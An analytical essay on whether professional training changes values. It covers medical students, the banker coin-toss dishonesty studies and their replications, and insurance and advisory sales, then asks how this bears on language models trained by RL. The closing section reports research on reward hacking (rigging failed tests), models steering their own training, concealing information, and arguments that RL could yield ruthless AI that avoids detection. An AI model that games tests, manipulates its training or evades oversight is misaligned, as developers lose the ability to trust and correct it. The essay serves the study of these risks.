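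A rival team at Columbia University studied other schools and described students who increasingly thought of themselves as doctors. On this view, students learn attitudes the work will demand, such as "detached concern", which combines care for a patient with emotional distance. Bloom thinks each team accurately described one kind of medical school. Detached concern is hard to classify, since a doctor might adopt it only with patients or might slowly become more distant from everyone.

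Later research suggests that the cynicism extends beyond school. *Learning To Doctor* (1988) examines four first-hand accounts of medical school and describes students struggling to keep sight of the patient in a setting that works against it. According to *The loss of student idealism in the 3rd-year clinical clerkships* (2001), students in their first year of hospital work became less idealistic about elderly patients, people with chronic pain, and the profession. Graduates will keep seeing such patients, so a reaction to exams can't easily explain this. But the change was in attitudes toward particular groups, and the students were still in the setting where it developed.

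Bloom also describes a study in which Osler Peterson's team watched general practitioners in North Carolina at work and rated their performance. Among doctors aged 28 to 35, those with better medical school records performed better, but this link essentially disappeared among older doctors. Bloom suggests that the culture of practice had replaced the school as the main influence. That would be a large adjustment to the workplace, but the older doctors had also trained in an earlier period, when medical schools were different.

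Peterson's team also found that doctors with more skill and knowledge showed more concern for their patients. The relationship was slight, but it counts against the idea that becoming good at medicine makes people callous. Medical schools may leave values alone. At one leading school, Caplovitz found that teachers and students judged each other by skill and knowledge, not values.

### Bankers and a coin toss

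An experiment can compare similar people who differ only in which part of their lives they are thinking about, which an observer in a hospital can't do. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tried this with bank employees in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They reasoned that people have several identities, each with its own norms, and that reminding someone of one identity makes its norms more influential. If banking culture favours dishonesty, reminding bankers of their job should make them less honest.

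Cohn and colleagues recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either work or leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Participants knew before each toss which side would win $20, so they could claim up to $200 by lying without being caught.

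Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported wins on 51.6 percent of tosses, which honest people could easily get by chance. Those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2 percent, which implies that they misreported about 16 percent of their losing tosses (8.2 out of 50), compared with about 3 percent in the leisure group. The 61 people in the work group therefore made around 50 false reports in 610 tosses. The calculation can't show whether a few people lied nearly every time or many lied once.

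Cohn and colleagues also tested two other groups. They asked professionals from other industries about their own jobs, to see whether thinking about any job makes people lie. They asked students about banking, to see whether the topic encourages lying by making people think of money.

| Reported wins | Control questions | Questions about work or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank employees | 51.6% | 58.2% |
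| Other professionals | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students | 57.9% | 56.4% |

Only the bankers reported more wins after the questions about work. The other two groups reported slightly fewer, but those differences could be due to chance. Bankers reminded of their work also agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Banking culture encourages dishonest behavior, research suggests* (2015). Cohn and colleagues concluded that banking culture weakens the norm of honesty.

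In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal describes the key question as whether the culture makes employees dishonest or dishonest people choose to work in banks. The design deals with selection well, because everyone in the main experiment had chosen banking and was randomly assigned to think about either banking or leisure. It also bears on lasting change, because if years in a bank had permanently weakened these people's honesty, those thinking about leisure should have lied too. Taken at face value, the result is close to an ideal demonstration of situational adjustment.

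### Objections to blaming the culture

Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accept the figures but dispute the explanation. Bankers who had thought about work lied roughly as often as the students and the other professionals did. The bankers who had thought about leisure were the unusual group, because they hardly lied. Perhaps thinking about free time made bankers more honest. No set of questions is truly neutral, so Vranka and Houdek recommend using several control groups.

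Even if the questions about work did cause the lying, bankers may have been living up to a bad reputation rather than following their colleagues' norms. In a survey for the same study, members of the public expected bankers to report about as many wins as prison inmates, and more than doctors. Maréchal and others had also found that prisoners cheated more when reminded of their criminal past. Vranka and Houdek note that, in that case, the researchers acknowledged that society's label might have influenced the prisoners.

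A check in the original study also counts against the explanation based on norms. Cohn and colleagues paid a separate group of 142 bankers for correctly guessing how many wins bank employees had reported. Thinking about work did not raise their guesses. If it had reminded them of a workplace where everybody cheats, they should have expected more cheating.

Vranka and Houdek also suggest that questions about a stressful job could make bankers feel they deserve more money. They doubt that the results from students rule out an effect of thinking about money, because students could win only $5 per toss and may have wanted to distance themselves from bankers.

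Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, proposes an explanation based on skill. The coin toss was also a contest, because participants received their winnings only if they reported at least as many wins as another, randomly chosen participant. If the other participant is honest, someone who reports five wins has a 62 percent chance of receiving $100, an average of about $62. Someone who reports eight has a 99 percent chance of receiving $160, an average of about $158. Falsely reporting three extra wins, at $20 each, therefore adds about $96 to the average payment.

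Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, takes Stöckl's point to be that bankers are good at weighing risk against reward, and that the questions about work may have led them to use this skill instead of being honest. Collins finds this interesting but close to splitting hairs. Stöckl's point does suggest how competence could affect conduct without changing values, if people look for the best payoff out of practised habit when they would otherwise have thought about honesty. But the bankers still had to lie to get the money, and the experiment did not measure their skill.

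Collins thinks the result is noise. The title of the piece is a parody, meant to show that the same figures could be used to claim that bankers are unusually honest outside work. The sample was small, and given the spread of the bankers' answers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 13 points, compared with the 6.6 points measured. When Cohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 employees of other banks, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant at the usual level.

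### The same test at two other banks

In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 768 employees of two commercial banks, one in the Asia Pacific region and one in the Middle East. They also tested three groups outside banking, two of them financial regulators. The reward was about $14 per toss, and the regulators' winnings went to charity.

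| Reported wins | Leisure questions | Work questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific bankers (620) | 53.0% | 54.0% | +1.0 |
| Middle Eastern bankers (148) | 54.9% | 56.9% | +2.0 |
| Asia Pacific employees outside banking (242) | 54.8% | 58.5% | +3.7 |
| Middle Eastern regulators (67) | 51.1% | 50.3% | −0.8 |
| European regulators (205) | 52.6% | 52.2% | −0.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The margin of error for the Asia Pacific bankers runs from about −1.7 to +3.7 points, which rules out an effect in that bank as large as the original 6.6. For the Middle Eastern bankers it runs from about −3.7 to +7.7, so their result is compatible with both the original finding and no effect. The largest difference was among employees outside banking, which fits poorly with the claim that bankers are special.

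All four groups of bankers, including the two from the original research, reported more wins after thinking about work. When Rahwan and colleagues combined all 976 people, they found a small but statistically significant effect, but much of it came from the original groups. At the two new banks alone, the difference was only about 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The reminder may not have worked properly in the Middle East. To check whether people had banking on their minds, the researchers asked them to complete word fragments. One fragment could become either "stock" or "clock", and of the 71 bankers reminded of their work, only two wrote "stock" and 47 wrote "clock". Rahwan and colleagues think the puzzle may have suited investment bankers better than commercial ones. The reminder clearly worked in the larger study, at the Asia Pacific bank, where the researchers used different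 words and people reminded of their work did complete more fragments with banking terms.

The new studies also did not support the explanation based on money and status. Bankers reminded of their work did not become significantly more materialistic. In the Asia Pacific bank, the researchers randomly varied whether winnings went to the employee or to a charity, and found no significant difference in reported wins, so personal greed can't easily explain the lying.

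### Which banks agreed to take part

Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many institutions worried about what the study might find, and a lawyer who helped with recruitment said firms feared that "the survey might identify weaknesses in their culture". The researchers therefore expect that only banks with a sound culture took part, in which case their results are weak evidence about other banks.

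This seriously limits how far we can generalize from the two banks, but it isn't enough to uphold the original conclusion. Managers who agree to a survey are presumably confident about their staff, but they can't know how employees will report coin tosses when nobody is watching. The Asia Pacific bankers weren't especially honest either. Their reports imply that they lied on 6 percent of losing tosses after thinking about leisure and 8 percent after thinking about work. The bank in the original study had also agreed to take part, and its managers may have been confident too, although they had less to fear because no such experiment had yet produced headlines about dishonest bankers.

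Individual employees could also decline to participate, and Rahwan (2022), in *Dishonesty*, reports that between 26 and 56 percent of people within the institutions did so. If dishonest employees were more likely to avoid the survey, the results would understate dishonesty, but the difference between the two sets of questions would not necessarily change.

In a published reply quoted by Collins, Cohn and colleagues argued that commercial banks may have a different culture from banks that also trade and manage investments. Collins objects that the original paper had not limited its conclusion to one kind of bank. Cohn and colleagues also pointed to the publicity their study had received. About 30 percent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of similar research, but thinking about work raised reported wins by about one percentage point both among them and among the others. Publicity may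 have influenced which banks took part, but it doesn't seem to explain the small effect at this bank.

Collins also describes an experiment by Huber and Huber in which financial professionals behaved more honestly when the task had a financial context, the opposite of the 2014 result. Huber and Huber changed the setting of the decision, whereas Cohn and colleagues changed which identity people had in mind. A financial setting may remind professionals of rules and supervision as well as profit. If so, whether they become more or less honest may depend on which part of their role they are thinking about.

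### Selection into finance

The coin tosses provide little evidence that banks recruit less honest people. In the original study, bankers who had thought about leisure reported significantly fewer wins than other professionals did, and in the Asia Pacific region the two groups did not differ significantly. In Bardi and colleagues' study, by contrast, business students already valued power more than psychology students did before their courses began, and at Zurich future business students gave less to charity before they specialized.

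Rahwan and colleagues suggest that more honest people may have chosen banking in the country of the original study. But most of these bankers had been in the industry for years, so their answers reflect who entered banking, who left, and anything the job had done to those who stayed. The groups also differed in other ways. About 61 percent of the original study's bankers were men, compared with 88 percent of its other professionals. The coin toss also measures only lying, and people can care about money or power without being willing to lie for it.

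### A bankers' oath

Chicago Booth Review reports that Cohn and colleagues proposed ethics training, changes to financial incentives, and an oath for bankers similar to doctors' Hippocratic Oath. The oath would remind employees of their responsibility to society. Such a reminder makes most sense if bankers have kept their values but the job distracts them from those values. Someone who has stopped caring about clients would have less reason to take the oath seriously.

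The timing of an oath would probably also matter. The questions in the experiment came just before the coin tosses, while a banker who swears an oath on joining a firm may not think of it again for years. If thinking about work raises lying from 6 percent of losing tosses to 8 percent, as it may have done at the Asia Pacific bank, an oath that only removed this effect would still leave lying at 6 percent. To reduce lying further, the oath would have to make bankers more honest in general, which is harder than reminding them of what they already believe.

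### How far conduct and values come apart

Modest evidence suggests that a role can change people's conduct without changing their values, so that they comply with an institution without believing in it. The Kansas medical students behaved differently in front of the faculty than in private, and some law students applied to large firms while still calling themselves public interest lawyers. But the evidence of what these students believed comes largely from their own accounts.

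The bankers' experiment could have been much stronger evidence, because it measured behaviour with real money and randomly assigned participants' frame of mind. But it supports at most a small effect, and the explanation for that effect is uncertain. Collins points out that the result doesn't show that months of working in a bank have little influence on honesty. Records of misconduct among financial advisers are closer to everyday work, but they also reflect how firms pay and supervise people.

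In Rahwan and colleagues' Asia Pacific sample, 38 of the employees outside banking had once worked in it. Among these 38, those who thought about work reported significantly more wins than those who thought about leisure, which raises the possibility that norms learned in a bank can outlast the job. But only 16 of them were in the group that thought about work, and the questions were about their current occupations, not banking.

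## Payment by results in sales and financial advice

In the coin-toss experiments, bankers who lied took money from researchers, but when a salesperson lies, the customer loses. Many insurers and fund companies pay their sellers by commission, usually a share of what the customer spends, and the seller earns it whether or not the product suits the customer. Sales is therefore a good field for studying how incentives affect values. There seems to be no long-term study of salespeople's moral values, but researchers have recorded what sellers recommend, what they buy for themselves and how often their customers complain.

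These records are hard to interpret, because paying for results can lead to the same bad sale in different ways. Suppose an agent sells a pensioner an expensive policy she doesn't need. He may know she doesn't need it but want the commission, while still believing it is wrong to cheat people. He may have talked himself into thinking the policy is good, because his living depends on selling it. Or years of selling may have changed his values, so he no longer cares what happens to her. He could also have misjudged the policy for reasons unrelated to pay, such as an error in his training manual.

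### Learning to sell

In *Fast Food, Fast Talk*, Leidner studied how McDonald's and an American insurer, Combined Insurance, controlled the way their staff dealt with the public. At the insurer, trainers coached Leidner on exactly what to say, how to stand and when to make eye contact. Trainees built up a "Positive Mental Attitude" by chanting "I feel happy! I feel terrific!" and learned ways to overcome a customer's resistance. Leidner's publisher describes the company as trying to standardize "the workers' very selves".

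Workers can recite a script without being changed by it. Some McDonald's workers liked their routines because these protected them psychologically from unpleasant customers. A worker who regards the words as the company's can leave them behind at the end of a shift, which is situational adjustment. An attitude such as optimism is harder to leave behind. Optimism also helps an insurance agent on commission, because an agent who feels sure that customers will be glad of the policy has less reason to stop when they hesitate. But optimism is not a moral value, and an optimistic agent may be honest or dishonest.

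Sellers can also learn to mislead customers without being told to. In *Power, corruption and lies*, Brannan describes taking a job at a new British call centre in 2008, without revealing the research, to see how this happens. The company sold protection for lost or stolen bank cards. Banks told customers to activate their new cards by ringing a number that connected them to the company, whose agents used the call to sell its products. Many of the cards would have worked without the call, so the job involved deception even before any agent decided to deceive anyone. Brannan argues that by learning and repeating the sales call, agents themselves produce a culture in which mis-selling is normal.

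Brannan also reviews research on how such selling comes to seem acceptable. Karstedt and Farrall argue that inside a sales firm, risk and opportunity lose their moral meaning, so exploiting a customer looks like a legitimate choice. McBarnet finds that people generally regard gaming the rules as "not strictly illegal". Knights and McCabe describe bank staff who were interested in their customers' welfare but set it aside because welfare, unlike sales targets, is hard to measure.

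An agent who makes such excuses probably still holds the value he is violating, since someone who saw nothing wrong with exploiting customers would not need an excuse. But people also make excuses to satisfy others, and repeating an excuse every day could eventually weaken the agent's commitment to the value.

### Life insurance agents in India

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) measured the quality of life insurance agents' advice by sending them trained auditors posing as customers. The auditors followed memorized scripts and did not know what the researchers were testing. In most visits, the choice was between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which costs more and also builds up savings.

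In one of the researchers' examples, a 35-year-old man could pay a private insurer 15,140 rupees a year for ten years. He would get 137,782 rupees at the end, or his family would get a little over 200,000 if he died. He could instead buy term insurance for 3,409 rupees a year and put the other 11,731 into government savings certificates paying 8 percent. He would then have 169,942 rupees at the end, 23 percent more than the insurer would pay, or his family would get about 2 million if he died.

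But the agent earns more by selling the whole life policy. One Indian bank capped first-year commission at 35 percent of the premium for whole life policies and 25 percent for term insurance. At those rates, the agent in this example would earn about 5,300 rupees from the whole life policy and 850 from the term policy.

In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended whole life insurance or something similar. The researchers then had auditors say they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but only 9 percent of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, 5 percent of agents recommended term insurance alone to customers who needed cheap cover, and 74 percent recommended whole life alone.

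Agents' recommendations depended on customers' needs and beliefs as well as on commission. The researchers randomly varied what customers needed and which product they had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation when the customer needed cheap cover, and 10 points more likely when the customer had merely heard that it was good. Agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have led to a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer may be a poor way to close a sale.

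Some results suggest that at least some agents knew enough to recommend the better product, and did so more often when it helped them compete. When customers needed term insurance but had heard that whole life was good, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the customer had heard this from a rival agent rather than a friend. Customers who seemed to know about insurance also got better advice.

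From July 2010, the law required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which invest the customer's savings in shares. The share of visits in which agents recommended these policies to customers who asked about them fell from 80 to 90 percent before the change to 40 to 65 percent afterwards. Agents mostly switched to whole life policies, which paid a high commission that they did not have to disclose, and became no more likely to recommend term insurance. The later visits included more agents of the state insurer, but a drop of 19 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences. Agents seem to have been hiding their commissions, although an agent who sincerely thought a policy was worth the money might also avoid a disclosure that could put customers off.

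Other evidence suggests that some agents did not understand the products. The official study guide for new agents said that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance. One agent told an auditor that term insurance was only for government employees, and another offered a whole life policy while calling it term insurance. Anagol and colleagues leave open how many agents knew they were recommending the worse product. The study also had no comparison group of salaried agents, so although it shows how bad commissioned agents' advice can be, it does not show how much of the problem commission causes.

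### Advisers who follow their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) tested the motives of Canadian financial advisers by looking at what they bought for themselves, since an adviser who knows that a product is bad should avoid buying it. The study used records from two firms covering 3,276 advisers' personal portfolios and about 488,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers earned commission on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first. They favoured funds whose managers pick investments, although index funds, which track a market, usually cost less and tend to do better after fees.

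| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index and similar funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly cost of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Past-year performance of funds bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Yearly trading in ordinary accounts, as a share of the portfolio | 34% | 52% |

The advisers invested their own money in the same way as their clients' money, and by some measures worse, which suggests that greed does not explain the clients' poor returns. After costs, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than a comparable passive investment would have. The advisers would have earned about 0.75 points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

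The test could easily have turned out differently. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study by Levitt and Syverson, who found that estate agents keep their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. The agents apparently know that waiting brings a higher price, but don't act on this for their clients.

The advisers do not seem to have bought expensive funds only to persuade clients to do the same. More than 400 advisers in the data left the industry, and most of them kept their accounts. After leaving, they went on buying funds that had recently done well, and their funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same type. Advisers whose own portfolios were large relative to their clients' had the most to lose, but they invested more like their clients than other advisers did.

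Advisers' sincere beliefs could still be self-serving if commission helped to create them, but then their own investments should have changed after they began selling. Linnainmaa and colleagues tracked advisers for up to ten years from the start of their careers and found no apparent trend in fees or in the tendency to buy recent winners. Some advisers had already been clients of the same firms. Their own purchases averaged the 67th percentile of past performance before they became advisers and the 63rd afterwards, so selling didn't make them chase recent winners more.

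The researchers conclude that the firms don't seem to have shaped advisers' beliefs, and suggest that people may become advisers partly because they already believe in picking funds. This would be selection on beliefs rather than on values. But the comparison with advisers' earlier lives is imperfect, because they were clients then and another commissioned adviser may have chosen their funds. Some may also have already worked for the firm in another job.

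Commission could also fill a profession with sincere believers through attrition, without changing anyone's mind. The advisers in this study were franchisees who had to attract enough clients to survive. Those who bought costly, poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their peers. An adviser who recommended cheap index funds might have earned too little to stay.

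Linnainmaa and colleagues reported in *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Chris Robinson, a finance professor quoted in Morningstar's *Is it unethical to be incompetent?*, argues that the finding applies to a significant number of advisers, not to advisers in general. Canadian financial firms also gave one of the three researchers funding for the work, and the industry has an interest in seeing costly advice blamed on error rather than greed.

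### Misconduct among colleagues

Sincere error can't explain why some advisers trade without a client's permission. Such misconduct tends to cluster in certain workplaces, which could be because coworkers influence each other or because dishonest people choose to work together. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) separated these explanations by studying 483 mergers of American advisory firms between 1999 and 2011. They counted an adviser as having committed fraud if a customer had made a complaint, such as one about unauthorized trades or unsuitable investments, that had not been dismissed or withdrawn.

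Suppose a firm with honest branches in Boston and Chicago merges with a firm that has a history of fraud in its Boston branch but not in its Chicago branch. The two firms combine their offices in each city. The first firm's advisers all go through the same merger, but only those in Boston get new colleagues with bad records. If the first firm's Boston advisers then commit more fraud than its Chicago advisers, the firm's overall culture and its reasons for merging can't explain the difference.

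Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud were 38 percent more likely to commit fraud in the next three years. If 16 in every 1,000 would otherwise have done so, about 22 would now. In 5,000 simulations that reassigned advisers to branches at random, the effect was never as large. Leaving out supervisors made almost no difference, so the result doesn't depend on lax managers who joined in the merger and then committed fraud themselves. The effect seemed stronger between colleagues of similar age or the same ethnicity, though the evidence for this was weaker.

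Since the study counts complaints, some of the increase could reflect better detection, for instance if branches with bad records attract closer attention. An adviser's own past mattered much more than new colleagues did. Of advisers who had committed fraud in the three years before a merger, 15.2 percent committed fraud in the three years after, compared with 1.7 percent of the others.

New colleagues could change an adviser's conduct without changing the adviser's values, by demonstrating a technique or showing that offenders rarely face consequences. After regulators expelled the firm Stratton Oakmont, many of its advisers moved elsewhere, and their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds, which suggests that those colleagues had at least learned how. In Research Live's *Viral actions*, Gerken says that misconduct is "rarely formally taught" and points to the spread of both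 knowledge and social norms. In a summary for managers published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers say that even the most honest employees become more likely to offend. Their data do show an effect on advisers with clean records, but nearly all advisers had clean records, presumably including some who had never been tempted.

### Separating knowledge, belief and values

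What sellers buy for themselves is a good indication of whether they are knowingly doing wrong or sincerely believe in what they sell. The Canadian advisers mostly bought what they sold, which suggests sincere belief. Nobody checked what the Indian agents bought for themselves, and their behaviour fits a mixture of knowing wrongdoing and sincere belief. It is harder to tell whether pay produced a sincere belief, because that requires observing people before anyone in the business has influenced them.

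None of these studies can distinguish agents who knowingly do wrong from agents whose values have changed. An agent who feels guilty about selling a bad policy and one who feels nothing will both recommend it to clients and avoid buying it themselves. The evidence on former Canadian advisers can't distinguish them either, because those advisers no longer had clients to treat well or badly. The high rate of repeat fraud among American advisers suggests a lasting disposition, but they may have had it before they took the job.

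A firm that moved its existing sales staff from commission to salary could provide a better test. If unsuitable recommendations stopped at once, the staff had probably known the products were unsuitable and still had some concern for customers. If the recommendations continued, auditors could ask the staff whether they had bought the same products for their own families. Those who had would probably believe in the products. The strongest candidates for a change in values would be staff who had avoided the products but still recommended them with nothing to gain. Showing that their values had changed would also require a measure of how much they cared about customers before they started selling.

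## Whether evidence about people applies to language models

A firm can rarely find out how much its salespeople cared about customers before they started selling, but a developer can test a language model before and after each stage of training. For a model that already exists, these tests are better evidence than any study of a human profession. But developers also want to predict the effects of much more reinforcement learning on models they haven't built yet, and people often base such predictions on human professions.

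The argument for applying evidence about people to language models depends on three claims: that learning a profession changes people's values, that capability RL contains whatever causes the change, and that a model will react to those causes as a person would. The first claim is only partly true, because selection, job offers and the demands of a role explain much of what looks like a change in values. But training does seem to change some values, such as Argentine conscripts' attachment to their country. Whether this evidence applies to models depends on the other two claims.

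### What capability RL shares with a profession

People who learn a profession acquire six things together, and capability RL provides only some of them.

| Professional training | Capability RL |
|---|---|
| Skill | Skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding |
| The field's ideas | Few new ones, since the model has already met the textbooks in pretraining |
| Approval of peers and superiors | Usually none, unless several agents work together |
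| Pay and promotion | A score for success |
| A professional identity | None directly, though value training may already have given the model a character |
| Repeated practice | Repeated attempts at a very large number of tasks |

Practice on the job has the closest counterpart in language model training. Rossetti and colleagues suggested that a job can change people by rewarding behaviour that goes against their traits until they adjust. Reinforcement learning changes a model in almost the same way, by rewarding certain behaviour so that the model produces it more often.

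In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. This makes the score different from pay. An insurance agent knows about the commission, wants it, and can earn it while disliking the sale, whereas a model can't spend its score and may have no information about it. Pay can change what a person does without changing the person, but RL always changes the model, even if the change is only a narrow habit.

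Much of the drift away from public interest law depended on which employers made offers, how early, and at what salary. Capability RL has no counterpart to careers, job offers, living expenses, debt or a private life, so we can learn very little about models from this evidence.

A model could be easier to change than a person because it has no private life. A police officer can use hobbies to pursue values that the job neglects, but during capability RL every adjustment comes from tasks that the developer chose, unless the developer mixes in other training to maintain the model's values. In this respect RL is more like boot camp than law school. But recruits in boot camp also hear drill sergeants talk constantly about honor, and training on mathematics problems includes no similar talk about values.

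### Training that nobody chose

Evidence from conscripts and students with randomly assigned teachers applies better to models than evidence from volunteers, because a model does not choose or leave its training. The Yale experiment found an effect on generosity and the study of the Argentine draft lottery did not, but in both cases the changes resembled what the institution taught. Conscripts became more attached to their country, and students taught by economists became more concerned with the total payoff. If models are similar, the content of the training tasks should affect their values more than becoming skilled does.

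A model could still influence its own training to some extent. RL can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so a model that understood the process could prevent a behaviour from being strengthened by not trying it. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* cites a demonstration in which a model earned high scores with attempts that also expressed its preferred motives. It adds that leading reasoning models already meet some of the requirements for doing this deliberately. Developers also choose which versions of a model to release, so a public model's values may partly reflect which versions they rejected.

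### The persona selection model

It isn't obvious why a network that learned by predicting text should react to training as a person would. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives a reason based on two claims about how language models work. The first is that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text requires some grasp of the people in it. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

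The second claim is that later training refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely determine how the system behaves. Marks and colleagues think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with a character in a novel.

On this account, each piece of training works like evidence about who the Assistant is. A developer can predict its effect by asking what sort of character would give this response in this situation, because training will make the Assistant more like that character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a 90 percent probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and a 10 percent probability that it is a cheat. When a program fails its tests, the honest programmer rigs the result 5 percent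 of the time and the cheat 50 percent. If training rewards one rigged result, the probability of the cheat rises from 10 to 53 percent (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the cheat, 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the honest programmer, and 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53). If training rewards a correct answer that both characters would give equally often, the probabilities stay the same.

Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it purely as updating on evidence goes somewhat too far. But the calculation shows how, on their account, a model could become much more skilled without becoming less honest. Context also matters, because if the user had asked for a rigged result as a demonstration, both characters would have provided one, and the request rather than dishonesty would explain the behaviour.

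Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to be a good actor. The two children may do very similar things, but they learn different things about themselves from the praise. The researchers therefore recommend reasoning about a model much as a parent or teacher reasons about a child, to predict both what the Assistant will do and how training will change it.

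The same comparison applies to the practice that professionals get. A law student who argues whichever side the instructor assigns is like the child in the play, because everyone knows it is an exercise, while a call-centre agent who misleads a real customer is closer to the bully. This might explain why studies of law students found little change in moral judgment, though those studies were small and nobody has tested the explanation.

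Several experiments support the persona account. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even stating that the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses such names is most likely from that period. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits from the characters they resembled. Other researchers have found that models represent the Assistant with many of the same internal patterns they use for people in ordinary text.

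But some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people are good at explaining a result once they know it. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious. According to the persona account, this happens because malicious people write such code. But careless people write it too, so the same account could have explained a model that became only careless. Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing.

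Models also differ from people in ways that a human-like character doesn't easily explain. When people in one experiment judged someone, it made no significant difference whether that person was a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated the experiment with two older models. Profession accounted for 66 percent of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 23 percent in GPT-4o's, compared with 1 percent in people's. Part of this difference may arise because one model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of 600 different people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models and people chose different goals when they could decide what to learn. Telling the models to act like human participants made little difference.

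### How complete the persona account is

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether fully understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict the system's behavior. On one extreme view, the network only runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character in it. On the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. This second view is popularly pictured as a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

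Between these extremes, a system could mislead people even though none of its characters lies. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up, and that character would sincerely deny knowing the results. The system would still be concealing information it contains, and studying the character's honesty would not reveal this.

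In one of their experiments, the Assistant's preferences appeared in text written in a user's voice. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the network usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances before its later training. The result could mean that the Assistant's traits leaked into the other characters or that the network acquired preferences of its own.

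Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the persona account to be fairly complete. First, later training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The evidence for this is mixed, since models in one study struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models in another seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, adapting an existing character is easier than building a new source of goals, just as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

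They expect the first reason to weaken as developers use more RL, because more training gives a network more opportunity to learn something new. They are less sure about the second, which might fail if developers trained AIs for work unlike anything a human character does, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once. RL can create goal-directed behaviour without human examples, since networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the research, mentions the same worry that longer and more intensive training could make AIs less like personas. Marks and colleagues found their account no less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they were reporting an impression from experience and had not measured it.

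### Why RL might overwhelm the character

An employer can influence a worker only through what the worker sees, hears and does. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights directly, and it can run for more attempts than a person could make in a lifetime. It may therefore change a model in ways that no career could change a person, even if the model starts out with a human-like character.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) makes a broad version of this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes thinks an AI can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. In Byrnes's view, an AI that imitates people will be roughly as decent as they are, but one that searches for results will be ruthless unless someone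 prevents it. For example, penalizing only the lies that someone detects teaches it to avoid getting caught. Humans also pursue results, but Byrnes says that evolution gave them social instincts that hold them back, and that nobody knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

This argument is mainly about a future kind of AI that would learn by RL from the start. In February 2026 Byrnes believed that language models still got almost all their abilities from imitation, which would make evidence about people fairly relevant to them. A commenter objected that this is becoming less certain because RL makes up a growing share of training. The commenter also suggested that RL might produce an AI that pursues results but has human-like goals, because it started from imitation. Byrnes replied that if an AI kept learning for long enough without new human data, the influence of pretraining would be diluted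 away.

Developers could try to prevent this by repeating character training throughout RL. But character training relies on what the model has learned from human writing, where people who say they will be honest usually try to be. Developers can count on this pattern less as RL takes the model further from human writing.

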